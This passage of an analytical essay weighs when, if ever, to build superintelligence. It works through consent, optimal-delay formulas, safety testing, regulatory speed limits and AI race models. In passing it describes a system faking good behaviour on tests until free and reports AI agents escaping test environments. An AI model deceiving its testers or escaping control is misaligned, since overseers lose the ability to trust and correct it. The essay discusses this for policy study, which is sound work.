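MacAskill and his co-authors mention straw polls that come closer to the real choice. People were generally unwilling to accept a 50% chance of death in exchange for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. This supports Häggström's view that people do not want such gambles, at least when the risk of death is high. But straw polls are weak evidence, and MacAskill and his co-authors suggest that a plain desire not to die may have affected the answers.

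All these surveys of the public sampled only Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population and are among its richest people, with more to lose than most. A majority in Nigeria or India might answer differently, and Häggström's condition requires asking them too.

### Can consent be informed when nobody knows the risk?

Superintelligence has no track record for voters to consult, so it may seem that they could never give informed consent to it.

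Requiring people to know the odds before they can consent seems too strict by the standards of medicine. The first people to take an experimental drug don't know the odds, but doctors still regard their consent as valid if they understand that nobody does. Voters could likewise learn what the experts know, which is that estimates of the danger run from under 1% to 95% or more, that none of them rests on much evidence, and that no test will settle the matter.

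But people in a drug trial can usually drop out, and a harmful drug mostly harms those who volunteered, whereas nobody could opt out of living in a world with a superintelligence. The source of the information is also a problem, because companies test their own models before release. Häggström argues that these tests cannot cover every situation a model will encounter. They also work only if the model is not deceiving its testers, which is one of the things they are meant to check. People who agreed to a launch because the system had "passed its safety tests" would have misunderstood what they were agreeing to.

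Voters can still make part of the decision without knowing the odds. In that case, the answer depends heavily on how much weight to give the worst outcome and on whether future generations count as much as the living. These are questions of value, which AI researchers have no special authority to answer. But voters cannot usefully approve superintelligence on the condition that the danger is below 2%, because no one could tell them whether a particular system met that condition. A vote for a ban or a fixed-length delay avoids this problem, since anyone can check whether it is still in force.

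## Deciding whether to wait, and how long

Unless people build superintelligence at once or give it up forever, they must decide how long to wait. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer and may show them how dangerous it is. Meanwhile, people go on dying of diseases it might have cured, and everyone still faces other dangers, such as engineered pandemics.

If nothing can reduce the uncertainty about safety, the evidence will be no better in ten years. Someone who refuses to build today because the danger is unknown will have the same reason to refuse then, and someone willing to build then could build now and save many of the people who would die in between. The choice is therefore between now and never, unless research would make the system safer in ways nobody can confirm, just as a surgeon may improve with practice even if nobody records how the patients do.

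### What information is worth

Suppose that the chance of extinction is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, and that a five-year study would show which. The table gives the expected years of life per person, using Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year.

| Choice | If success brings 1,400 years | If success brings 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 700 | 30 |
| Never build | 40 | 40 |
| Study for five years, then decide | 634 | 49 |

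If success brings 60 years, the study is the best choice, because people can then build in the safe case and refuse in the dangerous one. If success brings 1,400 years, building at once is better, because about 12% of people would die during the study and miss the benefits, while in the dangerous case the study would save only the 40 years people had left anyway. At today's actual death rate, fewer than 4% would die during the study, and the study's value would rise to 691 years, nearly as much as building at once.

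If people wait five years to study the risk, learn nothing and then build anyway, they can expect 622 years of life instead of the 700 they could expect if they built immediately. Someone with a break-even risk of 97% also has no reason to wait to find out whether the danger is 10% or 50%, since they would build either way.

### A rule for when to stop waiting

In a 2014 book, Bostrom distinguished state risk, which builds up the longer a condition lasts, from step risk, which comes with each advance. The existence of nuclear weapons is a state risk. Launching a superintelligence is a step risk, but a successful launch may end many state risks.

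Bostrom cites a simple rule for weighing the safety gained by waiting against the risk from other dangers in the meantime, from a model that Damon Binder published in 2021. The best time to launch is when the yearly proportional increase in the chance of a successful launch equals the state risk, which is the chance that other dangers destroy humanity in that year. For example, if another year of research would raise the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a proportional increase of 2.5%, and the state risk is 1%, it is better to wait.

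The rule can justify long delays. If research cuts the danger from superintelligence by 10% a year, and other dangers have a 0.1% yearly chance of causing extinction, humanity should wait until the danger from superintelligence falls to about 0.9%. Starting from 50%, that takes about 38 years. If the other dangers are ten times as great, humanity should launch when the danger from superintelligence reaches about 9%, after 17 years.

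Binder's rule concerns the survival of humanity. Bostrom applies similar reasoning to the people alive today, whose yearly chance of dying is much higher than humanity's yearly chance of extinction. His formula for the best number of years to wait is:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

- *p*₀ is the chance of extinction if people launch today.
- *r* is the rate at which research reduces that chance. A fall of 10% a year gives *r* = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.
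- *m*₀ and *m*₁ are, as before, the yearly chances of dying without superintelligence and after a successful launch, 2.5% and about 0.07%.

The formula comes from comparing the gains and losses of waiting a little longer. Let *p* be the danger at that moment. Another year of research raises the chance of a successful launch by about *r* × *p*. But each person has a chance *m*₀ of dying during the year, and would lose out only if the launch would have succeeded, so the expected loss is *m*₀ × (1 − *p*). Living through the year also has value, about one year in 1,400, or *m*₁. The gains and losses balance when *p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), and people should launch once the danger falls to that level.

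If the danger falls 10% a year, it is best to launch once it reaches about 18.6%. That takes 9.4 years from an initial danger of 50%, and about eight months from 20%. If the danger is already below 18.6%, it is best to launch at once.

If research makes no progress, *r* is zero and the level becomes 1 − *m*₁/*m*₀, which is Bostrom's break-even risk of 97%. In that case, there is no reason to wait and then build.

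### Checking the death rate

Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5% is more than three times the actual rate, which is about 0.76% (62 million deaths a year among 8.2 billion people). Statistics Times gives a similar figure for 2025, 7.67 deaths per thousand people. Using 0.76% in the formula lowers the acceptable danger at launch from 18.6% to about 6%. The best wait then rises from 9.4 years to about 20 if the danger starts at 50%, and from eight months to about 11 years if it starts at 20%.

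This rough check, which Bostrom does not make, is valid only for short delays. A constant rate of 0.76% would give people another 132 years of life on average, which is far too many. As Our World in Data's *Death rate* (2024) explains, such rates do not adjust for age, so an older population has a higher rate even if people of each age are equally healthy. The people alive today are ageing, so their death rate will rise. If it had reached 1.2% by launch, the best wait from 50% would be about 16 years.

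Bostrom's figure, by contrast, exaggerates the harm of a short delay, because it implies about 205 million deaths in the first year. His conclusion that most waits should last less than ten years depends partly on this figure.

Under the formula, the best time to launch also differs greatly between the old and the young. An 80-year-old with a one-in-eight chance of dying each year would do best to launch at once, even at a 50% danger. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to bring. While their death rate stays that low, the formula gives them no reason to accept any danger that research could still reduce.

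### Why fast and slow progress both favour an early launch

The next table gives the best wait for each rate of progress. The last column uses today's death rate, with the same caution about long delays.

| Yearly fall in danger | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% | Starting at 50%, actual death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
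| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 25 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years | 20 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 5.7 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.2 years |

When progress is very fast, a short wait is enough. If research cuts the danger by 90% a year, a 50% danger falls to 0.5% in two years, and waiting longer gains little. When progress is very slow, waiting achieves little. At 1% a year, the first year cuts a 50% danger by only half a percentage point. On Bostrom's death rate, 2.5% of people die in that year, and half of them would have survived a launch, so the loss is 1.25 points, which is more than the gain. At the actual death rate the loss is only about 0.4 points, so waiting is the better choice in the last column. The longest waits occur when progress takes decades but each year's reduction in danger is still larger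 than the loss from deaths.

Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the wait. A 3% yearly discount raises it from 9.4 years to 11.3. If the danger starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the discount changes the answer from launching now to waiting 29 years. If the danger does not fall at all, the discount changes the answer from launching now to never launching. But if success would also make life twice as good, discounting is partly a reason to launch earlier, because people want the better life sooner, and the 11.3-year wait falls to 6.7 years.

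With better medicine, fewer people would die while waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that, even without superintelligence, the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. A 50-year delay would then carry the same risk of death as a delay of less than ten years today. So if less capable AI can supply many of the cures, it weakens the case for launching superintelligence early, even before the cures arrive.

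All these waits depend on *r*, which nobody can measure if no test shows how safe a system is. People can still justify a delay if they have some reason to believe that research is reducing the danger. Suppose the danger starts at 50%, and research is equally likely to cut it by 10% a year or to do nothing. On Bostrom's death rate, the best wait is then about 5.6 years. People would launch without knowing whether the research had worked, but waiting would still raise their life expectancy from 700 years to about 750. If they thought the research had less than about a 22% chance of working, they should not wait at all.

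### Pausing once a capable system exists

The discussion so far has assumed that the danger falls at a constant rate. Bostrom expects it to fall fastest just after developers have a system capable of becoming a superintelligence but before they deploy it widely. Once that system exists, safety researchers can study it directly instead of relying on weaker ones, run it under tight restrictions and use it to speed up their own work. He calls this period of rapid progress a "safety windfall" and expects progress to slow as researchers solve the easier problems.

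In one of his scenarios, the danger falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. The table gives the best length of pause for someone who discounts the future by 3% a year, values each extra year less than the one before, and expects life to become twice as good.

| Danger when the system first exists | Best pause | Danger at launch |
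|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 1% |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.5% |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 26% |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 32% |

Each pause ends when the risk begins to fall more slowly. If the risk starts at 50%, for example, the first 1.3 years cut it to 26%, but the next five would cut it only to 20%. Even the best pause can leave a very high risk at launch, because this calculation counts only people alive today.

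Bostrom also considers letting developers reach the capable system sooner. Suppose the system is five years away, the danger is 50%, and research before then cuts that danger by only 5% a year. The best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would be to get the system immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years.

The advice depends on the windfall, and the rates in the scenario are assumptions. Researchers would plausibly learn more from the real system than from its weaker predecessors, but a system more capable than the researchers might also be harder to understand. Bostrom's model also treats the system as harmless until launch, but the AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environments in July 2026 did harm during testing, and a much more capable system could do far more. To pause, a developer would also need a large enough lead over its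 rivals.

The best length of pause also depends on death rates before launch. If they had already fallen to the level Bostrom expects after a successful launch, the best pause from 50% would be 6.3 years instead of 1.3, and from 80% it would be 18 years instead of 6.3. If death rates doubled, the pause from 80% would shrink to 2.6 years. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise is more likely than a sudden fall at that stage, since AI just short of the required level could help people make bioweapons or set off a major war.

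### Imperfect tests

A test can be useful without proving that a system is safe. In another of Bostrom's models, developers do not know how dangerous their new system is. Its chance of causing extinction is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, for an average of 50%. They test the system each time safety work has cut that chance by another fifth, and the probability that it fails a test equals its current chance of causing extinction.

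If we ignore the progress made before the test, one pass lowers the average danger from 50% to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%. The tests are much worse at distinguishing between moderate dangers. A system with a 10% danger passes 90% of the time, and one with a 20% danger passes 80%. If the two were equally likely at first, five passes in a row would make the 10% danger only 1.8 times as likely as the 20% danger. Developers could therefore rule out the worst systems but could not confirm that the danger was below a limit such as 2%.

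With such tests, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it fails, rather than fix a date in advance. In the scenario from the last table, tests delay the average launch from 3.9 years after the system first exists to about five, and cut the average danger at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a scenario with faster progress in later years, they bring the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the average danger slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. People still gain overall, because developers no longer spend years holding back systems that probably didn't need the delay.

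These gains are small, at most 3.6% of expected value in the eight scenarios Bostrom tries. He attributes this partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. Real tests could also show researchers what to fix. But tests help only if the people in charge are willing to delay when a system fails.

The model also assumes that dangerous systems fail tests more often than safe ones. But a system that recognises a test might behave well until it is free. Suppose every system with a danger of 50% or more did this and always passed. The average danger among systems that passed would then be slightly higher than before the test, 51% instead of 50%, because only the safer systems would ever fail. Häggström points to growing evidence that today's AI systems are beginning to have the situational awareness that such deception requires. Before waiting for test results, people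 therefore need reason to think that a dangerous system could not fake them.

### Speed limits

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish two ways to learn about a new technology. People learn by doing when they develop it further or use it more widely and see what happens. They learn by waiting when they keep it at the same scale and watch for side effects, some of which take years to appear. Learning by doing is risky because the expansion may be irreversible, but waiting postpones the benefits.

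In their model, the technology is either good or bad, and nobody knows which at the start. In each period, a company decides how far to expand it. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may gain more than society if the technology is good or suffer less if it is bad. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the company knows or wants, so it looks for the policy with the best result in the worst case.

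Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit is such a policy. It is a cap on how far the company may have expanded the technology by each date, and the regulator revises it as evidence arrives. The argument has three steps:

1. Work out how fast the regulator would expand the technology if it were in direct control, and make that the limit.
2. The company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. In that case, no policy can do better than direct control, so no policy can guarantee more than direct control would achieve.
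3. If the company knows more, it may choose to go slower than the limit. It is at least as keen to expand as society is, so if even the company prefers to hold back, society does at least as well as under direct control.

The speed limit therefore always does at least as well as direct control. A tax on expansion could do worse, because it might stop a company from expanding a technology it has good reason to think is safe. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is also the only policy offering this guarantee which the regulator would never have reason to replace later. This matters for superintelligence because companies may not believe that a government will keep to its rules.

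The guarantee covers the company's knowledge and motives but not the danger. A speed limit does not avoid the problem of unknown odds, because the regulator still needs a probability that the technology is bad to set the limit. The model also treats harm as a loss that grows with the technology's scale, and leaves out any event that kills everyone and ends all learning. That omission makes learning by doing look safer than it would be for superintelligence.

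If people learn nothing from expanding the technology or from the passage of time, only an improvement in safety itself can justify going slowly. The regulator's beliefs never change, so without such an improvement, whichever level of the technology is best at the end is also best at the beginning. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for the possibility that people may find ways to make a bad technology good.

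### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

Governments may want to promise both that the risk of an AI catastrophe will stay below some level and that development will not fall too far behind. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines when they can keep both promises. Catastrophe here means a permanent loss of human control, not necessarily extinction.

Gan models a company that divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable AI and research on safety. Each AI system the company has carries a state risk for every month it exists, and each advance to a stronger system carries a step risk. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both risks for every later system.

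The numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In that example, going from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan adds two limits. The combined chance of catastrophe from three companies can be at most about 5% in any one month, and no stage of development can arrive more than 12 months late.

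Without safety research, the state risk of the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling. To get below the ceiling, researchers would have to halve the risk about 5.8 times. If the company used all its computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work would take about 17 of the 30 months the deadline allows. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan estimates, no plan could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

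This minimum leaves no computing power for developing the AI. Gan therefore also describes a plan that could work, in which the company spends the first 12 months only on safety and then develops the AI at the original pace. The available computing power quadruples during that year, so repeating the original research takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and nearly all the rest can go to safety. The results depend on how unproductive safety research might be:

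| Lowest productivity the government cannot rule out, compared with Gan's estimate | Can it keep both promises? | Chance of catastrophe at that productivity | Loss of services to customers over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 57% | No | | |
| 57% to 69% | Unknown | | |
| 69% | Yes, with a year of safety research first | 8% | 13% |
| 100% | Yes, with 7.5 months of safety research first | 8% | 4.1% |

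Giving up 13% of five years' services to cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8% looks well worth doing, though the loss falls almost entirely at the start because customers get nothing for the first 30 months. If the original development took 36 months instead of 18, the five-year loss would be 43%.

The monthly ceiling also limits total risk less than it seems to. If the monthly risk stayed just below the ceiling for 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77%. The plan's total risk is much lower because its monthly risk stays far below the ceiling for most of that time.

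Slowing down without productive safety research can increase the danger. In one of Gan's examples, a rule limits capability research to 7.7% of computing power, which stretches development from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. This is because the company takes the same steps, with the same risk from taking them, but spends longer with each dangerous model.

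A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if safety research achieves nothing. The first model is not very dangerous, and computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company later gets through the more dangerous stages faster. But this result depends on the assumption that advancing faster doesn't make each step more dangerous. If it does, the pause could increase the risk.

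The best time to pause is also earlier in Gan's model than in Bostrom's. If safety research is equally productive throughout, a 12-month pause works best at the start, where it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If instead stronger models make safety research three times as productive, and half of what researchers learn early on no longer applies by the end, the best time is about nine months in. A pause then leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, only slightly below the 30% for an immediate pause. After about month 16, a pause at the usual level of safety research increases the danger, because the company already has such a dangerous model. Bostrom can recommend a later pause because his main model includes no danger from the system before launch. Which of them is right depends largely on whether developers can contain a very capable system while they study it.

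The inputs to Gan's scenario are judgements rather than measurements. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, and Gan infers how much safety research can achieve from the same group's view that a stricter regime would cut the chance of catastrophe to 40%. A starting figure below 75% would not change the 57% and 69% thresholds, because Gan would lower the ceiling in proportion. The model also assumes that assessors can measure the monthly danger and that the danger ends once development is complete.

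Regardless of those numbers, a government can promise both safety and speed only if it can say that safety research achieves at least a certain amount. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, and if no test can establish that minimum, the government will have to give up one of the promises. In Gan's scenario, keeping to the ceiling delays development by 25 months if safety research is half as productive as estimated, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. If safety research achieves nothing, the final model never gets below the ceiling, and the delay is permanent.

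## Allowing for others who may build it anyway

If a company or government chooses not to build superintelligence, somebody else may still build it, perhaps less carefully. Anyone making that choice therefore has to compare the danger of their own system with the danger of a rival's.

### When abstaining lowers the danger

Three probabilities matter to a developer deciding whether to build:

- *p*₁ is the chance that its own system would cause a catastrophe, meaning either extinction or a permanent loss of human control.
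- *q* is the chance that a rival will build superintelligence if the developer abstains.
- *p*₂ is the chance that the rival's system, once built, would cause a catastrophe.

If the developer builds superintelligence, the chance of catastrophe is *p*₁. If it abstains, someone else may still build it, with probability *q*, and the chance of catastrophe in that case is *p*₂. Abstaining lowers the overall risk only if *q* × *p*₂ is less than *p*₁. With *q* at 80% and *p*₁ at 20%, *p*₂ must be below 25% (0.2/0.8) for abstaining to be safer.

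| Danger of the rival's system | Chance of catastrophe if the developer builds | Chance of catastrophe if it abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 8% |
| 20% | 20% | 16% |
| 25% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 20% | 32% |

The figure for *q* has to cover all rivals together. If there are five, and each independently has a 30% chance of building superintelligence, the chance that at least one does is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵).

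This comparison assumes that the first successful superintelligence, whoever builds it, protects people from any dangerous one that comes later. Without that protection, people would face both dangers. In the last row of the table, building would then bring a 46% chance of catastrophe (1 − 0.8 × 0.68), compared with 32% for abstaining. Building would be safer in that row only if the developer's system removed more than about half of the danger from the rival's. To do that, it might have to sabotage the rival's project or control what everyone else may build, and many people would object to a company doing either.

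Abstaining can also change what the rival does. If *p*₂ is 40%, abstaining becomes the safer choice once it brings *q* below 50%, which it could do by slowing the rival down or making an agreement more likely. If an agreement would stop everyone, a 38% chance of reaching one would be enough, because 0.62 × 32% is just under 20%. A rival under less pressure might also take more care, which lowers *p*₂. But a rival that sees a chance to overtake might speed up instead.

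The option with the lowest chance of catastrophe is not always best for people who want the benefits. Suppose *q* is 80%, and both systems carry a 20% chance of extinction. On Bostrom's figures, building gives people alive today an expected 1,120 years of life (0.8 × 1,400). Abstaining cuts the chance of extinction from 20% to 16%, but it gives them 904 expected years, because there is a 20% chance that nobody builds and people get only 40 years. Abstaining would give them more expected years than building only if the rival's system had less than a 0.7% chance of killing everyone. Someone who counts future generations could easily prefer the lower chance of extinction, since people who survive without superintelligence can still build it later.

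### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, thinks this may make the situation look harder than it is. He imagines two countries with the following chances of extinction:

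| What the rival does | If we go slowly | If we rush |
|---|---|---|
| Goes slowly | 10% | 50% |
| Rushes | 60% | 50% |

The table assumes that a country that rushes builds superintelligence first. If the rival rushes, we should rush too, because our system would be a little safer and we would rather run the world ourselves. If the rival goes slowly, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the chance of extinction, so we may well prefer to go slowly. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both countries going slowly is stable, and so is both rushing. Considering only the risk of extinction, going slowly is better unless the rival is more than 80% likely to rush.

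Whether Carlsmith's example is a stag hunt depends on how bad it would be to lose. Suppose a world that we lead is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and a shared world is worth halfway between ours and the rival's. If a world led by the rival is worth 0.5, going slowly together gives 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68, while rushing gives only 0.5. If a world led by the rival is worth 0, going slowly together gives 0.45, and rushing is better whatever the rival does. On these figures, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only for people who value a world led by the rival at less than about 0.11, which means they think defeat would be almost as bad as extinction.

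### A model in which the danger cancels out

The most pessimistic of three recent models is in Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026). Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, which Tan expects to surpass people at all cognitive work. The winner takes the whole prize if the system is safe, but both players suffer equally if it is not.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, the system has a 50% chance of being safe, building it subtracts 10 from the builder's payoff, and a catastrophe subtracts 300 from each player's. A player who builds expects 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 300 − 10, which is −110. A player who waits expects −150, because the rival builds and has a 50% chance of causing the same catastrophe. Building is better by 40, although both would be better off if neither built.

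If a catastrophe means a loss of 600 instead of 300, the player who builds can expect −260 and the one who waits −300. The difference is still 40, because both players suffer the loss, so it cancels out of the comparison. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear stand-off, where a country that holds back can expect to stay safe, so a worse disaster is a stronger deterrent.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes for which players build even though they expect to lose by it. In the example, the region runs from 20 to 320. Doubling the loss from a catastrophe raises the upper limit to 620 but does not change the lower one, so a greater danger widens the region. Tan concludes that a limited disaster would not slow the race unless it led governments to change what the players stand to gain or lose.

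Fear can even speed up the race. If a player thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%, the advantage of building first rises from 40 to 80. If the loss from catastrophe is set at 600, the advantage rises to 110. Tan calls the part of this advantage that comes from believing one's own system is safer the "saviour premium", and names Amodei and Elon Musk among those who have reasoned this way. In his November essay, Amodei says Anthropic's "race to the top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition for staff and customers to spread them. He denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

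One of Tan's two proposed remedies is a large deposit, which a developer forfeits if it deploys a system without an independent safety certificate. To make developers as careful as society would want, the deposit must be twice each developer's loss from a catastrophe, or 600 in the example. Tan admits that nobody could post enough to cover global ruin, but thinks a smaller deposit would still help. But if nobody can show that superintelligence is safe, an honest certifier would refuse every system, and every developer that deployed one would lose the same deposit no matter how careful it had been.

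The other remedy is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize, which needs no safety certificate. In the example, the share would have to be about 48%. A government that believes victory would bring lasting dominance seems unlikely to agree to give up nearly half the prize, and once one side had won, nobody could force it to keep the promise.

### A model in which firms stop if they can see each other stop

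In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result. In their model, two firms improve their technology at the same speed until they decide to stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. Every advance risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Using existing technology carries no such risk, so once both firms have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning money.

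If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the proportional gain in profit from advancing a little further no longer exceeds the chance of disaster. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and want to stop too. Competition may still take the technology further than a monopolist would.

The result changes if firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops then falls behind while its rival keeps advancing, and the danger continues until the rival notices. If this takes too long, both firms may race until disaster strikes. In one of the numerical examples, if the model's time units are read as years, racing forever is a stable outcome only when a firm takes more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped. That is a long time, but the example also assumes extreme danger, with about a 63% chance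 of disaster for each year of racing.

Trust matters as well. Suppose each firm thinks the other might be a "crazy type" that never stops, and takes two years on average to notice a stop. The same example then gives these results:

| Chance each firm gives to the other being rational | What two rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both race until disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | Both stop at once, or both race until disaster |
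| Above about 17% | They usually stop |

If two rational firms each think there is a 50% chance that the other is rational, the chance that they race forever is at most about 4%. But if those beliefs are accurate, there is a 75% chance that at least one firm is the irrational type that never stops, in which case the disaster happens anyway.

Faster news about whether the other firm has stopped can also do harm. At about 8% trust, two rational firms can agree to stop together if that news takes longer than about 2.3 years. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, the agreement fails, because each firm would rather keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If it takes less than about seven months, a firm would be willing to stop first. Inspections that speed up the news, but not by enough, could therefore undermine an agreement to stop together.

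### A model in which fear of catastrophe can stop the race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that each choose whether to race or pause. A state that races gains speed but has an assumed 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses may still win, and if it does, it causes no catastrophe. The model has four possible cases, depending mainly on how bad the states think a catastrophe would be.

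The table applies the model's formulas to a race in which the winner takes everything and the states are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. A cost of 1 means a catastrophe is worse than defeat by as much as victory is better than it. The last column is for a state with a 90% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

| Case | What the states do | Cost of catastrophe if they are evenly matched | Cost of catastrophe if one is far ahead |
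|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.0 |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the other races | Does not occur | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Safe harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.7 |

If the states are evenly matched, a state should therefore pause even if its rival races, provided it thinks the gap in value between defeat and human extinction is at least ten times the gap between victory and defeat. A state with a 10% chance of winning should pause against a racing rival only if the cost exceeds about 16.8. The thresholds also fall if losing is less disastrous. If the loser keeps half the value of winning, evenly matched states can trust each other once the cost exceeds about 0.3, and should pause whatever the rival does once it exceeds about 3.9.

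Subversion is the difficult case for a country with a large lead. The leading country has good reason to pause because it will probably win anyway, but its caution gives the country behind a better chance of catching up by taking risks.

The model makes pausing look safer than it is, because it assumes that a state which pauses and then wins faces no danger. If no test can show that a system is safe, the winner may still cause a catastrophe even after years of careful work. The paper also argues that states increasingly see a loss of control as harmful, but much of its evidence comes from Western experts, polls and governments, and a treaty would need the Chinese government to share that view.

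### Why the models disagree

The models differ mainly in what they assume about *q* and *p*₂. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will build if the player waits, so *q* is 100%. In the basic version, the rival's system is also exactly as dangerous as the player's own. Abstaining then cannot change the chance of catastrophe, so the danger cancels out. In an earlier RAND Corporation model that Tan mentions, players decide before the race begins, and a large enough danger can make mutual restraint stable.

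In Fudenberg and Koh's model, *q* depends on what the rival sees. A firm that visibly stops gives a rational rival a reason to stop, so *q* can fall to zero. The model also has no final prize that would make up for the disaster. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a state that pauses may still win with a safe system. When evenly matched states race, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If one pauses, it still has an 18% chance of winning, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 12%.

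Tan's assumption looks too strong for companies, because several of their leaders say they would stop if the others did. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so". Such statements are easy to make, but they are some evidence that *q* is not fixed.

All three models also assume that the players agree about the danger. A developer that thinks the chance of catastrophe is negligible will keep going whatever its rivals do, much like the crazy type, even if it is rational. Carlsmith points out that such a developer would not want an agreement. If no test can settle how dangerous superintelligence is, disagreement about the danger could last a long time and may be a bigger obstacle than the incentives in the models.

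### The 2026 dispute over pacing

Amodei set out a three-step plan in September 2026. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law would prevent this. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. He thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

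Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days earlier. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. That is a good reason for governments to set the pace, but it does not show that slowing down is wrong.

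In November, Amodei proposed laws to make pacing compulsory, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help build the next one. He still rejected stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that he believes people can build it safely.

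The AI Futures Project, which wants to delay superintelligence to 2040, replied that this does not go far enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the danger very small would take many years. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so it would probably need an agreement. Lifland wants the country to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate. If China seems determined to race regardless, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it can without losing, while trying to slow China down.

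Part of this dispute is about how quickly safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% today. After two years it would be 5% if research halved it every year, but about 16% if research cut it by a tenth every year. Reaching 1% would take about four years at the faster rate and 28 at the slower one. Amodei could be right that a year or two would greatly reduce the danger, but even at the faster rate it would not be very small by then.

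His specific proposals would also gain less than a year, on Lifland's estimates:

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying out | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These figures are the middle of very wide ranges, and the first row generously assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement. Amodei would let a government agency lengthen the waiting period substantially, so the law he wants could gain more time. As it stands, though, this measure would provide a few months, far less than the year or two he says would help.

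China is the other main point of disagreement. Leavy (2026) makes the usual objection in his title, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, endorses Amodei's answer that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. That answer supports a short delay better than a long one because, as Carlsmith notes, developers who use up a lead to work on safety have only as much time as the lead gives them.

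*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but says that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. It is unclear how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, or why manufacturing, energy and alliances would stop mattering. This matters for the race models, because the case for racing is much weaker if the loser keeps a good part of what it has.

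### What stopping together could cost

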